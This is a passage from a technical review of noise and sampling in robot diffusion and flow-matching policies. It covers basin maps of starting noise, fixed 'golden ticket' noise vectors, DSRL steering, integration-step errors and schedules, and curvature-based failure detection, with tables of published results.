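Counting the Gaussian samples that land in each basin gives an estimate of its probability. Grid points would give too much weight to the outer parts of the map, because the policy draws noise near the centre far more often than near the edges. In the earlier example, where 80 per cent of demonstrators steer right, the border lies at −0.84, so the left-hand basin covers 36 per cent of an axis from −3 to 3 but receives only 20 per cent of the noise.

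The exact velocity field gives reference shapes for the basins. For two equally common actions, the border between the basins is a straight line through the origin, perpendicular to the line joining the actions. For three equally common actions at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the basins are 120-degree sectors, by symmetry. Shifting all the actions together doesn't move the basins, so a basin's position depends on where the actions are relative to one another.

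Ma and colleagues prove that, for an exact field, the share of noise in a mode's basin equals that mode's share of the actions. They also prove that, for such a field, the basin is connected if the actions that count as that mode form a connected region, as long as training leaves a trace of noise in the finished action to keep the field's slopes finite. Separate islands of one colour in a complete two-dimensional map therefore suggest approximation error or a poor definition of the modes. Islands in a slice of a larger noise space are much weaker evidence of either problem, because a flat cut can pass through one connected basin several times.

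### A noise map from a trained policy

Ma and colleagues plotted such a map for their navigation task with four routes past a wall. They recorded the starting noise for the first chunk in each of 1,000 runs. Each chunk has eight actions of two numbers each, and they kept only the noise for the eight vertical numbers because the routes differ in height. They then projected this noise onto the two directions that best separate the routes.

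The four colours occupy different regions but overlap heavily. The average vertical noise rises with the height of the route, from −0.30 for the lowest to −0.18, 0.14 and 0.29. If this average alone determined the route, the lowest route would have an average of about −0.49 rather than −0.30, so the first noise sample influences the route but does not fully determine it. Some of the overlap may come from the later chunks, which each had their own noise. Classifying single chunks from one observation at the junction would give a cleaner map.

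A further test shifted the Gaussian to each of the four averages without narrowing it. Noise centred on the average for the lowest route sent 62 of 100 runs there, compared with about 20 per cent normally. Noise centred on the average for the second route sent only 29 runs along that route and 52 along the lowest. That is the expected result if the basins lie side by side in bands, because noise as wide as the original Gaussian can't single out a band in the middle.

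### Golden tickets

Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, used a single noise vector for the whole episode instead of fresh noise for each chunk. They call a vector that outperforms fresh noise a golden ticket.

They illustrate the effect on Avoiding, a task from the D3IL benchmark for imitating varied behaviour. The robot must reach a finish line without hitting any of three rows of obstacles. The demonstrations in their version contain two routes. They ran the policy with 300 fixed noise vectors, and the runs spread over many routes. A few vectors produced one of the demonstrated routes, and even fewer produced a route nobody had demonstrated.

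That last route may include a new chunk that denoising produced. But a run joins many chunks, so the route could also consist of recorded motions in an unfamiliar order. Measuring the distance from each chunk to the nearest recording would help to tell which explanation is right.

The best fixed vector beat fresh noise in 46 of 51 combinations of task and policy. The table gives some of the success rates, in per cent, including two of the cases where it did not.

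| Task | Fresh noise | Best fixed vector |
|---|---|---|
| Cube picking (real robot) | 80 | 98 |
| Cup pushing (real robot) | 40 | 100 |
| Can (simulated) | 42.8 | 95.0 |
| Threading (simulated) | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| Square (simulated) | 52.2 | 42.6 |

For cube picking, Patil and colleagues tried six vectors, and for Can they tried 5,000, each from 100 starting states. They tested the chosen vectors on separate episodes, but the count of 46 is still biased towards lucky searches. The best vectors gained an average of 30 percentage points on seven simulated tasks, but the average gain across three repeated searches was 20 points, and one task ended slightly below its baseline.

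### Why a fixed vector changes a whole episode

Suppose the noise gives every chunk a small sideways error. If the noise is redrawn for each chunk, the errors partly cancel, and after 25 chunks their sum is typically five times a single error. If the same noise is reused, the errors can all point the same way and add up to 25 times a single error. Reusing one noise vector can therefore ruin an episode, but it can also offset a fault that the policy repeats in every chunk.

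Fixed noise also helps a robot commit to one side. If two sides are equally likely and the situation stays ambiguous for four chunks, a robot that draws fresh noise for each chunk chooses the same side all four times in only one episode out of eight, on average. With a fixed noise vector, it keeps choosing the same side unless the changing observation shifts the boundary between the basins past that vector.

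The choice of noise vector can consistently affect the robot's speed and accuracy. In simulated cube picking, Patil and colleagues tried 400 noise vectors from 50 starting states each. Depending on the vector, the success rate ranged from about 5 per cent to nearly 100, and the average successful episode took between 180 and 220 steps. With one of the vectors tested on the real robot, it succeeded in only 2 of 50 episodes.

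The effect of a starting noise vector depends on the task. When SmolVLA started from the same vector on ten simulated tasks, it succeeded every time on one task and never on seven others. The observation and the instruction change F, so the same noise can give a good action in one scene and a useless one in another.

Reusing the same starting noise does not always help by itself. On Can, only 2.5 per cent of 200 random vectors beat fresh noise, while on a task with π0, more than half did. Either consistency helped on the π0 task, or a minority of very bad vectors lowered the result for fresh noise.

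### Learning to choose the noise

A golden ticket stays the same for every observation. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a small network to choose the noise for each observation. The method, DSRL, rewards the network when the robot succeeds and leaves the policy frozen.

The DSRL paper points out that many noises can lead to nearly the same action, especially where the demonstrators all acted alike, and calls this noise aliasing. One version of DSRL uses it to learn from fewer trials. It estimates how good an action is, then applies that estimate to every noise that produces a similar action. Without this step, learning took about twice as many samples on Square. The saving is consistent with broad basins, although it doesn't measure their size.

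On the Avoiding task, DSRL converges to one route. The frozen network still has basins of starting noise that lead to other routes, but DSRL no longer selects noise from them. Plotted runs from a steered policy that all follow one route are therefore not evidence of mode collapse in the underlying network.

The 2026 successor, *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering*, adds a learned shift to ordinary noise. A limit δ caps the average squared length of the shift. In the test with four equally good goals, runs still reached several goals at δ = 0.01 and 0.05 but only one at 0.1. On the Avoiding task, runs still took several routes at 0.01 and 0.05 but narrowed towards one at 0.3.

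These shifts are surprisingly small. If the four basins were equal quarters of a noise plane, moving every sample just inside one chosen quarter would require an average squared shift of 1, ten times the limit at which the runs collapsed. Because the limit applies only on average, the steering network may make its largest shifts in the few states where the goal is decided. It may also repeat a slight push at every step until the robot is clearly closer to one goal.

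### Keeping the noise at its usual length

A Gaussian noise vector with D numbers has a length close to √D, so a policy is rarely trained on much shorter or longer ones. On a simulated running task, the noise vectors DSRL selected grew far longer than √D as performance fell.

*LoRN* (Liu, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much deviation a policy tolerates by multiplying its noise by a constant. Cosmos3-Edge failed when the constant was below 0.95 or above 1.05, while DreamZero-14B worked from 0.1 to 1.2. Both are world-action models, which generate a video of the near future along with the actions.

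This affects how to draw basin maps for larger chunks. With D = 1,600, the usual length is 40. A slice that sets all but two coordinates to zero and runs from −3 to 3 contains no vector longer than about 4.2, so it shows only noises that the policy would never draw. A safer choice is to take two perpendicular noise vectors of the usual length, z₁ and z₂, and plot the outcomes along the circle

cos θ · z₁ + sin θ · z₂

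where every point has that same length.

A random slice can also miss a basin. Liu and colleagues prove that if a share p of all noises gives a good result, the probability that a random r-dimensional slice contains none of them is at most (1−p)^r. For p = 10 per cent, this bound is 3.4 per cent with 32 dimensions but 81 per cent with two. Their method therefore searches a slice with too many dimensions to plot.

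In the world-action models tested, the starting noise for the video affected the actions more than the starting action noise did. Choosing the video noise raised the success rate by 26.2 percentage points on average, compared with 7.1 for using DSRL to choose the action noise. A basin map for such a model should vary the video noise too, or at least hold it fixed.

### Whether nearby noises give different actions

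Patil and colleagues argue that nearby noises can lead to substantially different actions, and cite this as a reason to search by trial and error instead of following gradients. If this were true throughout noise space, a smooth-looking basin map would be misleading.

In the exact field, a small change in the starting noise switches the action chunk only near a border between chunks, and a random nudge rarely crosses a border when the noise space has many dimensions. With two equally common chunks and D = 1,600, a random nudge of length 1 moves the noise by about 0.025 along the line joining the chunks and switches the chunk in about 0.8 per cent of cases. For comparison, two independent noise samples are about 57 apart. A policy that has memorised many chunks has more borders, so small nudges would change its output more often.

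The ticket experiments measure whole-episode success, which is a poor test of the claim. Two nearby noises can give almost identical chunks whose small difference, repeated at every step, determines whether the gripper catches the cube. Success can therefore change abruptly with the noise even if F is smooth.

In *From Noise to Control*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about whole trajectories. They give the policy an extra input, a short list of numbers computed from a complete demonstration, and train it so that similar trajectories have similar numbers. When an obstacle blocks the usual routes, they fit these numbers to one new demonstration. Average success on four simulated tasks was 92.0 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent when they instead fitted the noise of an ordinary diffusion policy.

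This gap can't be attributed to the roughness of noise space alone, because in a third of the test scenes no demonstrated route was possible, and an ordinary policy may have had no suitable action for any noise. It is more informative to compare the method with and without the training term that matches distances. Removing that term cut success in the hardest drawer-closing scene from 100 to 11.7 per cent. The layout of a control space clearly matters to a search, but we learn little from this about how rough the noise-to-action map is.

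DSRL's successes suggest that the map from noise to action is often fairly regular. On a real pick-and-place task, DSRL raised success from 2 to 9 out of 10 after about 40 episodes. Learning that quickly would be difficult if similar noises produced unrelated actions. Patil and colleagues found that DSRL failed on π0 when it chose all 1,600 numbers in the noise separately, but they attribute this to the difficulty of estimating values in so many dimensions.

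A basin map can't show strips narrower than its grid spacing, and software that blends colours between points hides them completely. To check for this hidden roughness, a second map should show the distance between the chunks from neighbouring grid points, with a finer grid wherever that distance is large. Large distances along thin lines mark ordinary borders between basins, whereas large distances everywhere would support the claim of roughness.

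### Policies that barely respond to the noise

The Push-T policies that Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained have the opposite problem, because nearly every starting noise leads to the same side of the block. This can be consistent with the golden ticket results because the two experiments measure different things. The Push-T test counts how often the policy goes to each side, while a ticket's success may depend on differences of a few millimetres. The noise could have no effect on the side and still alter the grip.

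That can't explain the results on the Avoiding task, where different vectors produced different routes. Small differences in direction may have built up until the robot saw a different scene and took another route. The networks may also differ in how strongly they respond to noise. Long training is one possible cause, since the Push-T policies lost modes as training went on. However, Wagenmaker and colleagues could steer policies trained for 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000 epochs on the Can task almost equally well.

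The way training pairs noise with actions also affects which action the robot takes. Ma and colleagues trained a policy with a separate cloud of starting noise for each mode. On a cube-pushing task, the robot took the requested side in 99 to 100 per cent of runs when the noise came from that side's cloud. With one shared cloud, it did so in 50 per cent of runs for one side and 68 per cent for the other.

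Two tests on the same network would show which explanation applies. The first would compare the action chunks generated from a few hundred noise samples at a single observation. The second would hold each sample fixed for a full episode and compare the robot's routes. If the chunks were nearly identical but the routes differed, small differences would be growing over the episode. If the chunks already fell into separate modes, the network itself would be responding to the noise.

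## Errors from taking few integration steps

A policy evaluates its velocity field at only a few flow times, and between evaluations the action sample moves in a straight line along the last computed velocity. A plotted denoising path therefore depends on both the solver and the field, and either can cause a bad endpoint.

### Two actions, one step or several

In the obstacle example, where actions at −1 and +1 are equally common, the solver alone causes a failure if it takes a single Euler step, even with the exact field. At s = 0, every arrow points at the average action, 0, and is just long enough to get there by s = 1. The step follows the arrow all the way, so every noise sample ends at 0 and the robot drives into the obstacle.

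With two equal steps, a sample that starts at z first moves halfway to 0. At s = 0.5 the posterior mean is tanh(2x), which at x = z/2 equals tanh(z), and the second step lands exactly there. Any noise between −0.55 and 0.55 then gives an action between −0.5 and 0.5, so about 42 per cent of samples end more than 0.5 away from both valid actions. Repeating the calculation with more steps gives these shares:

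| Equal Euler steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples more than 0.5 from both actions (%) | 100 | 42 | 12 | 4 | 1.3 | 0.01 |

The last of K equal steps ends at the finished chunk that the network predicts at s = 1 − 1/K. Adding steps makes the path follow the field more closely, but it also makes the robot's action depend on a prediction made later in flow time.

In *Let It Be Simple*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the general rule that a single integration step with an exact velocity field returns the average of the action chunks demonstrated for that observation. The expected squared error is the total variance of those chunks, so a single step causes little error when the observation nearly determines the action.

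### Telling solver error from a badly learned field

A plot can separate solver error from error in the learned field by showing the same noise samples integrated twice under a fixed observation, once with the number of steps the robot uses and once with 100 or more. A line joins each pair of endpoints. Long lines mean that the solver is changing the actions. If bad endpoints barely move when the steps are increased, the network has learned the wrong field. For example, a network that predicted 0 as the finished action at every flow time would send all samples to 0 whether it took one step or a thousand.

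The finely integrated paths are a reference for the learned field only. They can all converge neatly on an action that nobody demonstrated.

*Trajectory-Consistent Flow Matching for Robust Visuomotor Policy Learning* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) plots both kinds of error for a one-dimensional toy problem. Flow time is on one axis and the action on the other, and colour shows how far each learned arrow is from its training target. A separate panel compares two solvers on the same field.

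A solver error that is visible in a plot may not reduce task success. *When One Step Is Enough* (Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues, 2026) compares the action chunks that policies generate in one step with those from their usual number of steps, starting from the same noise. For SmolVLA, the two differed by 29 per cent of the distance from noise to finished chunk, yet the policy succeeded more often with one step on the shorter LIBERO tasks, at 82.0 per cent against 72.2. XR-0, a model with 4.7 billion parameters, had an error of 9 per cent and did equally well either way. A small transformer had an error of 10 per cent, and using one step lowered its success rate on the long tasks from 68.4 to 53.8 per cent.

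### When one step is enough

Sujit and colleagues used simulation to compare one integration step with the usual four to ten in 36 cases. The results were equivalent to within 3 percentage points in 23 of them. More steps were better in four, one step was better in two, and seven were inconclusive. π0.5 succeeded on 94.4 per cent of the long LIBERO tasks with either setting.

The effect of taking fewer integration steps with π0.5 varies by benchmark. *Fewer Steps, Better Actions* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 50 two-armed tasks from the RoboTwin simulation benchmark, where it succeeded 59.8 per cent of the time with one step and 71.6 per cent with five. Nobody has run the same checkpoint on both RoboTwin and LIBERO to find out why the results differ. Chunk length may be part of the reason. In *Let It Be Simple*, one step beat ten on long LIBERO tasks with chunks of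 10 actions, but ten steps overtook it as the chunks grew towards 40.

Taking fewer steps can also reduce the variety of a policy's routes with little change in its success rate. On the Avoiding task, which has 24 valid routes, Sujit and colleagues ran π0.5 200 times at each step count. Success was 88.5 per cent with ten steps and 87.0 with one, but the number of routes in the successful runs fell from 19 to 8. With one step, three other policies each used a single route and almost never failed. This matches the two-action example, except that the learned average evidently led past the obstacles rather than into them. The result depends on the checkpoint. After longer training, π0.5 spread its successful runs slightly more evenly across routes with one step than with ten, but its success rate was only 73.5 per cent with one step, compared with 89.0 with ten.

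### When more steps make a policy worse

More steps don't always bring a trained policy's actions closer to the demonstrated ones, although they would if the field were exact, as in the table above. In *Ground Your Steps*, Yang and colleagues ran π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on 50 tasks from RoboTwin 2.0 with different numbers of evaluations. The uniform rows below give the policies' success rates, in per cent, for equal steps. The re-timed rows use the same networks with evaluation times the researchers optimised.

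| Evaluations | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, uniform | 67.7 | 68.2 | 68.0 | 67.7 | 66.9 | 66.6 |
| π0.5, re-timed | 70.9 | 71.7 | 70.8 | 69.6 | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| GR00T N1.7, uniform | 47.8 | 48.6 | 50.7 | 52.1 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| GR00T N1.7, re-timed | 51.0 | 51.9 | 51.7 | 52.5 | 53.0 | 51.8 |

With uniform steps, success peaks at four evaluations for π0.5 and at six for GR00T, then falls. Repeated rounds of testing typically differed by about half a point. The overall fall is larger than that, but π0.5's peak could just as easily be at five. Tang and colleagues found that π0.5's success barely changed, from 71.6 per cent at five steps to 71.5 at ten. With 2,500 episodes per setting, they could not rule out the 1.4-point fall that Yang and colleagues saw between the same two step counts.

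Yang and colleagues propose two causes, one that would make few steps less accurate and one that would make many steps less accurate. The first is curvature. An Euler step follows a straight line, so a few large steps miss the turns in a bending path. The second is late sensitivity. Near s = 1, small errors can grow quickly wherever several actions are still possible, and a solver with more steps evaluates the field more often there.

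They call the trend "consistent with" these causes. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim, since they did not measure how errors grew along the paths of failed runs. They also tested five ways of spacing five evaluations. Shifting the evaluations moderately towards the noisy end worked better than spacing them uniformly, while crowding them at either end lowered success.

### Dense-Jump and the late field

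An earlier paper, *Dense-Jump Flow Matching with Non-Uniform Time Scheduling for Robotic Policies* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025), found a steeper decline in smaller policies, using flow policies trained on three simulated control tasks. On Walker2D, in which a two-legged figure has to walk without falling, success rose from 68.8 per cent with one step to 84.6 with two, then fell to 66.6 with 64. Success peaked at four steps for making a humanoid stand up and at two for turning a pen in a robot hand, but fell by only about 2 or 3 points on both tasks by 64 steps.

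Their main explanation is that the field's Lipschitz constant goes to infinity at s = 1. This constant is the largest ratio of the difference between two arrows to the distance between their starting points. The argument has a gap, because they derive it from −x/(1−s), the exact field for a single action at 0. That field's constant does go to infinity, but its paths converge in straight lines, so Euler steps of any size follow them without error. Yang and colleagues make the general point that a large constant amplifies errors only if the field also pushes neighbouring paths apart in some direction.

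The Dense-Jump study's second explanation is that late velocity arrows turn towards training actions. From the middle of flow time onwards, the learned velocity pointed more towards the nearest training action than towards the expert's true action. This is weak evidence, because the researchers picked the training action nearest to the sample's current position. Such an action will lie roughly in the direction of travel even if the policy has memorised nothing. The explanation gets better support from Sun and colleagues' finding that long training worsens predictions on held-out actions mainly near the end of denoising.

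Too little training at late flow times could have the same effect. In *Let It Be Simple*, a policy trained almost entirely near the noisy end succeeded on 78.0 per cent of long LIBERO tasks with one integration step but 22.6 per cent with ten.

The Dense-Jump schedule avoids the late region, whatever causes the errors there. It takes all but one of its steps between s = 0 and s = 0.5, then jumps to the end. On Walker2D, this change raised the success rate of an ordinarily trained network from 71.2 to 87.4 per cent at 16 steps, and from 66.6 to 85.0 per cent at 64. The weights and the number of evaluations stayed the same, so the late evaluations were causing most of the loss in success.

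The jump causes errors when several actions are valid, because the final estimate always comes from s = 0.5. In the two-action example, about 27 per cent of samples would end more than 0.5 away from both actions even with very many steps before the jump, and the share is larger with fewer. When Yang and colleagues tested the method on RoboTwin, π0.5 averaged 59.6 per cent success with it, against 67.5 per cent with uniform steps, and the method's success rate barely changed with the number of steps. They had also retrained the networks with the method's own distribution of flow times, so the schedule may not have caused the whole drop.

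### Re-timing the steps

Yang and colleagues instead search for a separate schedule for each task and number of steps, without retraining. They want the generated chunks to be distributed like the demonstrated ones, but the data contain only one demonstrated chunk per observation. So they generate several chunks for each observation and compute the differences between generated and demonstrated chunks, and between pairs of generated chunks. If the policy reproduces the demonstrated distribution, these two sets of differences have the same distribution. Before comparing the two sets, they filter along each joint's sequence to reduce constant offsets. The search scores 96 candidate schedules on 200 recorded observations and keeps the one for which the two sets match most closely.

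The gain averaged 2.8 percentage points for both models. With four re-timed steps, π0.5 scored 5.1 points higher than with ten uniform steps and took 35 per cent less time per chunk. On a real robot, the gains were 1.8 points for π0.5 and 3.0 for GR00T, about the size of the random variation expected in 600 runs per setting.

In the schedule the search found for π0.5 on a block-sorting task, five of the ten evaluations fall between s = 0.546 and s = 0.550, where they add almost nothing, and the last is at s = 0.667 instead of 0.9. In effect, the schedule drops about half of its steps and avoids evaluating the velocity field at late s.

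A rival schedule, SharpEuler, places evaluations where the path bends fastest. It averaged 66.3 per cent for π0.5 and 45.1 per cent for GR00T, worse than the 67.5 and 49.2 per cent from uniform steps. With four evaluations on the same block-sorting task, its last evaluation for π0.5 came at s = 0.874, later than the uniform schedule's 0.75. At these step counts, late sensitivity or some other fault in the late field therefore seems to matter more than curvature, and following the learned path more accurately doesn't seem to be the best way to improve these policies.

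Another remedy keeps the schedule and corrects the endpoint. Tang and colleagues trained a second network to predict the difference between the generated chunk and the demonstrated one, which raised the success rate from 71.6 to 74.7 per cent at five steps. That difference includes both solver error and field error, so we can't tell from the gain which was larger. In a plot, the correction should have its own line style, because this last segment doesn't follow the velocity field.

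### Diffusion policies with two steps

Clipping is a further source of error in diffusion samplers. At each pass they estimate the finished chunk and clip every coordinate to between −1 and 1. *Two-Steps Diffusion Policy for Robotic Manipulation via Genetic Denoising* (Clemente, Yang et al., 2025) points out that the first estimates involve division by a number close to zero. Most coordinates overshoot, and clipping puts them at exactly −1 or +1, in a corner of the action space. The next pass then starts from an input unlike those in training. In a plot of the estimated finished action at every pass, the early points would pile up in the corners.

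Taking fewer steps reduces clipping. On four tasks with a simulated robot hand, the standard sampler's average score rose from 78 per cent with 100 steps to 92 per cent with five. But switching off the fresh noise raised the 100-step score to 97 per cent, so the noise lowered the score more than the number of steps did. Less noise also made clipping less frequent, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the noise reduction itself and how much from the reduced clipping.

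Denoising in two steps at the usual times almost always failed. Moving the two evaluations to noise levels 90 and 20 out of 100, and cutting the fresh noise to a fifth, raised the score to 95 per cent. Clemente and colleagues reached 97 per cent by denoising a population of chunks together. Before each step, they keep half the chunks, favouring those that look more like the training inputs, and replace the rest with copies of them. Paths plotted from this sampler would stop where it drops a chunk and branch where it copies one. The method made little difference on Robomimic, a set of simulated arm tasks that includes Tool-Hang.

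Clemente and colleagues warn that sampling with few steps and little noise favours modes near 0. They illustrate this with a distorted, low-contrast face from an image model, but did not count modes on the robot tasks. The two-action example shows an extreme form of the bias, since one step puts every sample at 0. When actions are scaled from −1 to 1, this bias might favour small movements over large ones.

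These scores also complicate the choice of sampler for a plot. DDIM, the deterministic sampler whose paths are easiest to draw, scored only 60 per cent with 100 steps on the hand tasks. Plotting its paths would show a much worse policy than the one with the noise switched off, even though both use the same network.

### Training for the steps the policy will take

Standard training checks the velocity at isolated points on the lines between noise and demonstrations. At run time, each step starts where the previous one ended, so errors can carry a sample into regions that were rare in training. Ahmed and colleagues therefore also train on short stretches of a path. They take four Euler steps from a point on a training line and penalize the difference between the total movement and the movement along that line. They also penalize changes in velocity over flow time and errors at the endpoint.

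They also replace Euler steps with a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which evaluates the field four times per step and combines the results. On a smooth field, halving the step size cuts the Runge–Kutta error roughly sixteenfold, compared with twofold for Euler. Their policy takes 30 Runge–Kutta steps, or 120 evaluations. The last evaluation is at s = 1, where Euler sampling never evaluates the field.

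When a robot had to put a pepper into a pot and then add the lid, the full method succeeded in 14 of 20 trials, while two earlier policies never finished. The method succeeded twice without the smoothness penalty and eight times when it used Euler steps. Chance could explain the gap between 14 and 8, so the evidence is stronger for the smoothness penalty than for the better solver. The many late evaluations evidently did no serious harm here, perhaps because training had made the late field smoother.

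The penalties may cause the policy to lose some of its modes. Each penalty either compares the network's movement with one randomly paired demonstration or discourages the field from changing direction over time. In the two-action example, the endpoint penalty alone is lowest when every sample ends at 0, and the exact field has to change direction to separate the two actions. Ahmed and colleagues counted successes but not modes, so plotting endpoints at an ambiguous observation would be a useful check.

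## Curved paths as a warning of failure

With a single demonstration, exact denoising paths are straight and have constant velocity. A path that bends or changes speed therefore suggests that other action chunks were still possible during denoising. Rao and colleagues score these deviations to warn that a robot may be failing. The score needs no extra network evaluations because the policy already computes the velocities.

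Earlier work on images used similar measurements. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) detects images unlike the training data from the speed and curvature of the path that connects each image to noise. The link between a curved path and an unfamiliar scene is less direct in a robot policy, because the path connects noise to an action, while the unfamiliar part is usually the observation.

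### Why a path bends

In terms of the posterior mean m, the exact velocity at a point x is

v = (m − x)/(1−s)

As the sample moves, x gets closer to m, but the remaining flow time also shrinks. Rao and colleagues differentiate the formula along the path and find that these two effects cancel, which leaves

dv/ds = (dm/ds)/(1−s)

The velocity changes only when the posterior mean moves. The covariance identity relates this movement to the spread of the action chunks that are still possible.

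They also argue that if demonstrations vary slightly around one action, the average bending grows in proportion to the variance. The argument assumes an exact field and leaves out the last part of flow time. It holds for an average over many noise samples, but a robot normally follows only one path per decision.

### Clear, ambiguous and unfamiliar observations

Rao and colleagues first plotted fields for a small network whose actions have two coordinates. They trained it on six artificial observations spaced evenly around a circle. Three of these had one cluster of correct actions, and three had two clusters at least 2 units apart. Three more observations, each halfway between trained ones, had no training data. For each plot they integrated the same 512 noise samples in 40 steps, so differences between the plots can't come from the noise.

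| Observation | Plotted field | Spread of endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster of actions | One sink | 0.08 |
| Two clusters | Two separate basins | 0.75 |
| No training data | Disordered | 0.44 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the endpoints, averaged over the two coordinates. It is larger for the harmless choice between two correct clusters than for the observation without training data, so an alarm based on spread alone would rank the harmless case as more worrying. The field's shape distinguishes the two better, at least in these cases. Rao and colleagues picked clear-cut cases for the figure: the tightest single cluster, the widest pair, and the observation without training data that had the most strongly curved paths.

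Rao and colleagues divided the plane into 676 cells, averaged the velocities of the samples that passed through each cell, and dropped cells with fewer than five. The 512 samples could not fill the plane at one flow time, so each arrow in these plots must combine several flow times. In the obstacle example, the arrow at x = 0.5 reverses direction as s grows, but a plot of this type would show only one average arrow there. Averaging can also create whirlpools that don't exist at any single flow time, so part of the disorder may come from the plotting method.

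For π0.5, Rao and colleagues drew the field on a plane spanned by the first two principal components, which are the directions in which a set of points varies most. The plots show one sink when the next action is clear, separate basins near contact with an object, and a disordered field under unfamiliar conditions. Rao and colleagues don't say which data they fitted the components to or how much of the variance the plane keeps, so it is hard to tell how much of the disorder exists in the full chunk space and how much comes from projecting it onto the plane.

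### Denoising acceleration

The score itself uses the full chunk space, so it avoids these plotting problems. Denoising acceleration, or accel, adds up the changes in velocity from one integration step to the next and divides the total by the mean speed:

accel = sum of |v_{k+1} − v_k| / mean of |v_k|

In the obstacle example, a path that starts at 0.5 and takes five Euler steps through the exact field has velocities of −0.50, −0.34, 0.04, 1.29 and 2.02. Successive velocities differ by 0.16, 0.38, 1.25 and 0.73, which add up to 2.52. Dividing this by the mean speed of 0.84 gives an accel of 3.0. With a single demonstration, all five velocities would be equal and accel would be 0.

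A path that starts at 2 under the same observation has velocities of −2.00, −1.42, −0.70, −0.44 and −0.44, and its accel is only 1.6. The score therefore depends on both the starting noise and how ambiguous the observation is.

Rao and colleagues also tested straightness, the distance between a path's two ends divided by the length of the path. The path from 0.5 moves inwards and then turns back, so its straightness is 0.60. The path from 2 slows down without turning, so its straightness is 1. Accel responds to changes in speed that don't bend the path in a plot of the action space.

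### Agreement with resampled actions

Generating many chunks from the same observation gives a direct measure of a policy's spread. Rao and colleagues did this for four models (π0.5, SmolVLA, GR00T N1.7 and VLA-JEPA) on three simulation benchmarks, and computed the rank correlation between spread and accel. A value of 1 means both measures put the chunks in the same order. All 12 correlations were positive, but their strength varied a lot. For π0.5, the correlation was 0.83 on D3IL, which includes the Avoiding task, and 0.38 on RoboCasa, a set of household tasks.

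Rao and colleagues drew the gripper's route through the obstacles in one D3IL run, coloured it by accel, and added the resampled chunks in grey. The grey chunks stayed close together where accel was low and spread into alternative routes where it was high. High accel in this run marked a choice between routes, which is not necessarily a sign of trouble.

The correlation usually improves if accel includes only the first part of the path. With π0.5 on LIBERO, Rao and colleagues varied the number of steps from 4 to 20. The best correlation was always between about 0.76 and 0.79, and it occurred when accel stopped about 40 per cent of the way along the path. They attribute this to the factor 1/(1−s), which magnifies late changes in velocity, including errors from the integration steps. The last change can be ten times as large as those in the middle but contain less information about the spread.

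Even with an exact velocity field, the curvature score can depend on the number of sampling steps. Suppose all demonstrators perform the same action, with random jitter of 0.01. A sample's velocity then stays almost constant until about 0.01 of flow time remains, when it changes by roughly the size of the sample's starting noise. A ten-step sampler last evaluates the field at s = 0.9 and misses nearly all of this change. A 1,000-step sampler would capture most of it, so harmless jitter would produce a high score. Leaving the end of the path out of the score removes this dependence.

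### From score to alarm

A robot generates dozens of chunks in an episode, and a single high score may mean little. Rao and colleagues therefore keep a running total C. After each new chunk, they replace

C with max(0, C + accel − μ − 0.25·σ)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of accel in successful episodes. Isolated peaks fade, while a long run of high scores adds up. They compute accel from the commands that the robot executes and leave out the end of the denoising path.

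They set the alarm level by recording the highest total in each of 50 successful episodes and taking the 46th smallest. If future successes resemble those 50, about 5 in 51, or 9.8 per cent, should exceed this level and cause a false alarm. Across all detectors and settings, the median false-alarm rate was 9.7 per cent.

The table shows the percentage of failed episodes that each detector caught at this false-alarm rate. ACE and STAC generate 32 chunks per decision and compare them. FIPER adds a check for unfamiliar observations to ACE. SAFE trains a small network on the policy's internal features, using 16 successful and 16 failed episodes.

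| Model and benchmark | Accel | Straightness | ACE | STAC | FIPER | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 85 | 78 | 85 | 90 | 81 | 80 |
| SmolVLA, LIBERO | 87 | 87 | 64 | 77 | 59 | 65 |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO | 53 | 58 | 68 | 62 | 67 | 70 |
| VLA-JEPA, LIBERO | 82 | 64 | 66 | 85 | 73 | 82 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 49 | 43 | 30 | 6 | 33 | 83 |
| SmolVLA, RoboCasa | 77 | 83 | 25 | 56 | 25 | 75 |
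| GR00T N1.7, RoboCasa | 55 | 60 | 62 | 54 | 60 | 23 |
| VLA-JEPA, RoboCasa | 40 | 42 | 42 | 49 | 42 | 59 |
| Average | 66 | 65 | 55 | 60 | 55 | 68 |

Accel came close to SAFE on average without using any failed episodes for training. It also varied less across repeated tests, with a standard deviation of 1 to 3 percentage points, compared with 5 to 9 for SAFE. But it missed a third of failures, and more than half in two of the eight settings.

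When failures are rare, even a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent can mean that most alarms are false. The π0.5 data on LIBERO contain 58 failures and 1,878 successes. At the reported rates, accel would raise about 49 correct alarms and 182 false ones, so roughly four in five alarms would be false. SmolVLA fails much more often on RoboCasa, and about four in five alarms there would be correct.

Rao and colleagues argue that many false alarms are partly justified. In some of these episodes, the robot dropped an object and picked it up again, or stalled briefly before finding its target, but the simulator counts only the final result. An operator might want to know about such moments, but stopping the robot would interrupt an episode that was going to succeed.

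### How early the alarm comes

In at least half of the detected failures, accel raised its alarm at least 18 to 34 chunks before the end of the episode, depending on the setting. This lead time does not show that the alarm came before the decisive mistake, because a failed episode usually continues long after that mistake, until its time limit. In one example, a pitcher slipped from the gripper around the 21st chunk. Accel then rose sharply, and the alarm followed several chunks later. This was too late to prevent the drop, but stopping the robot at the alarm would have avoided a lot of pointless movement.

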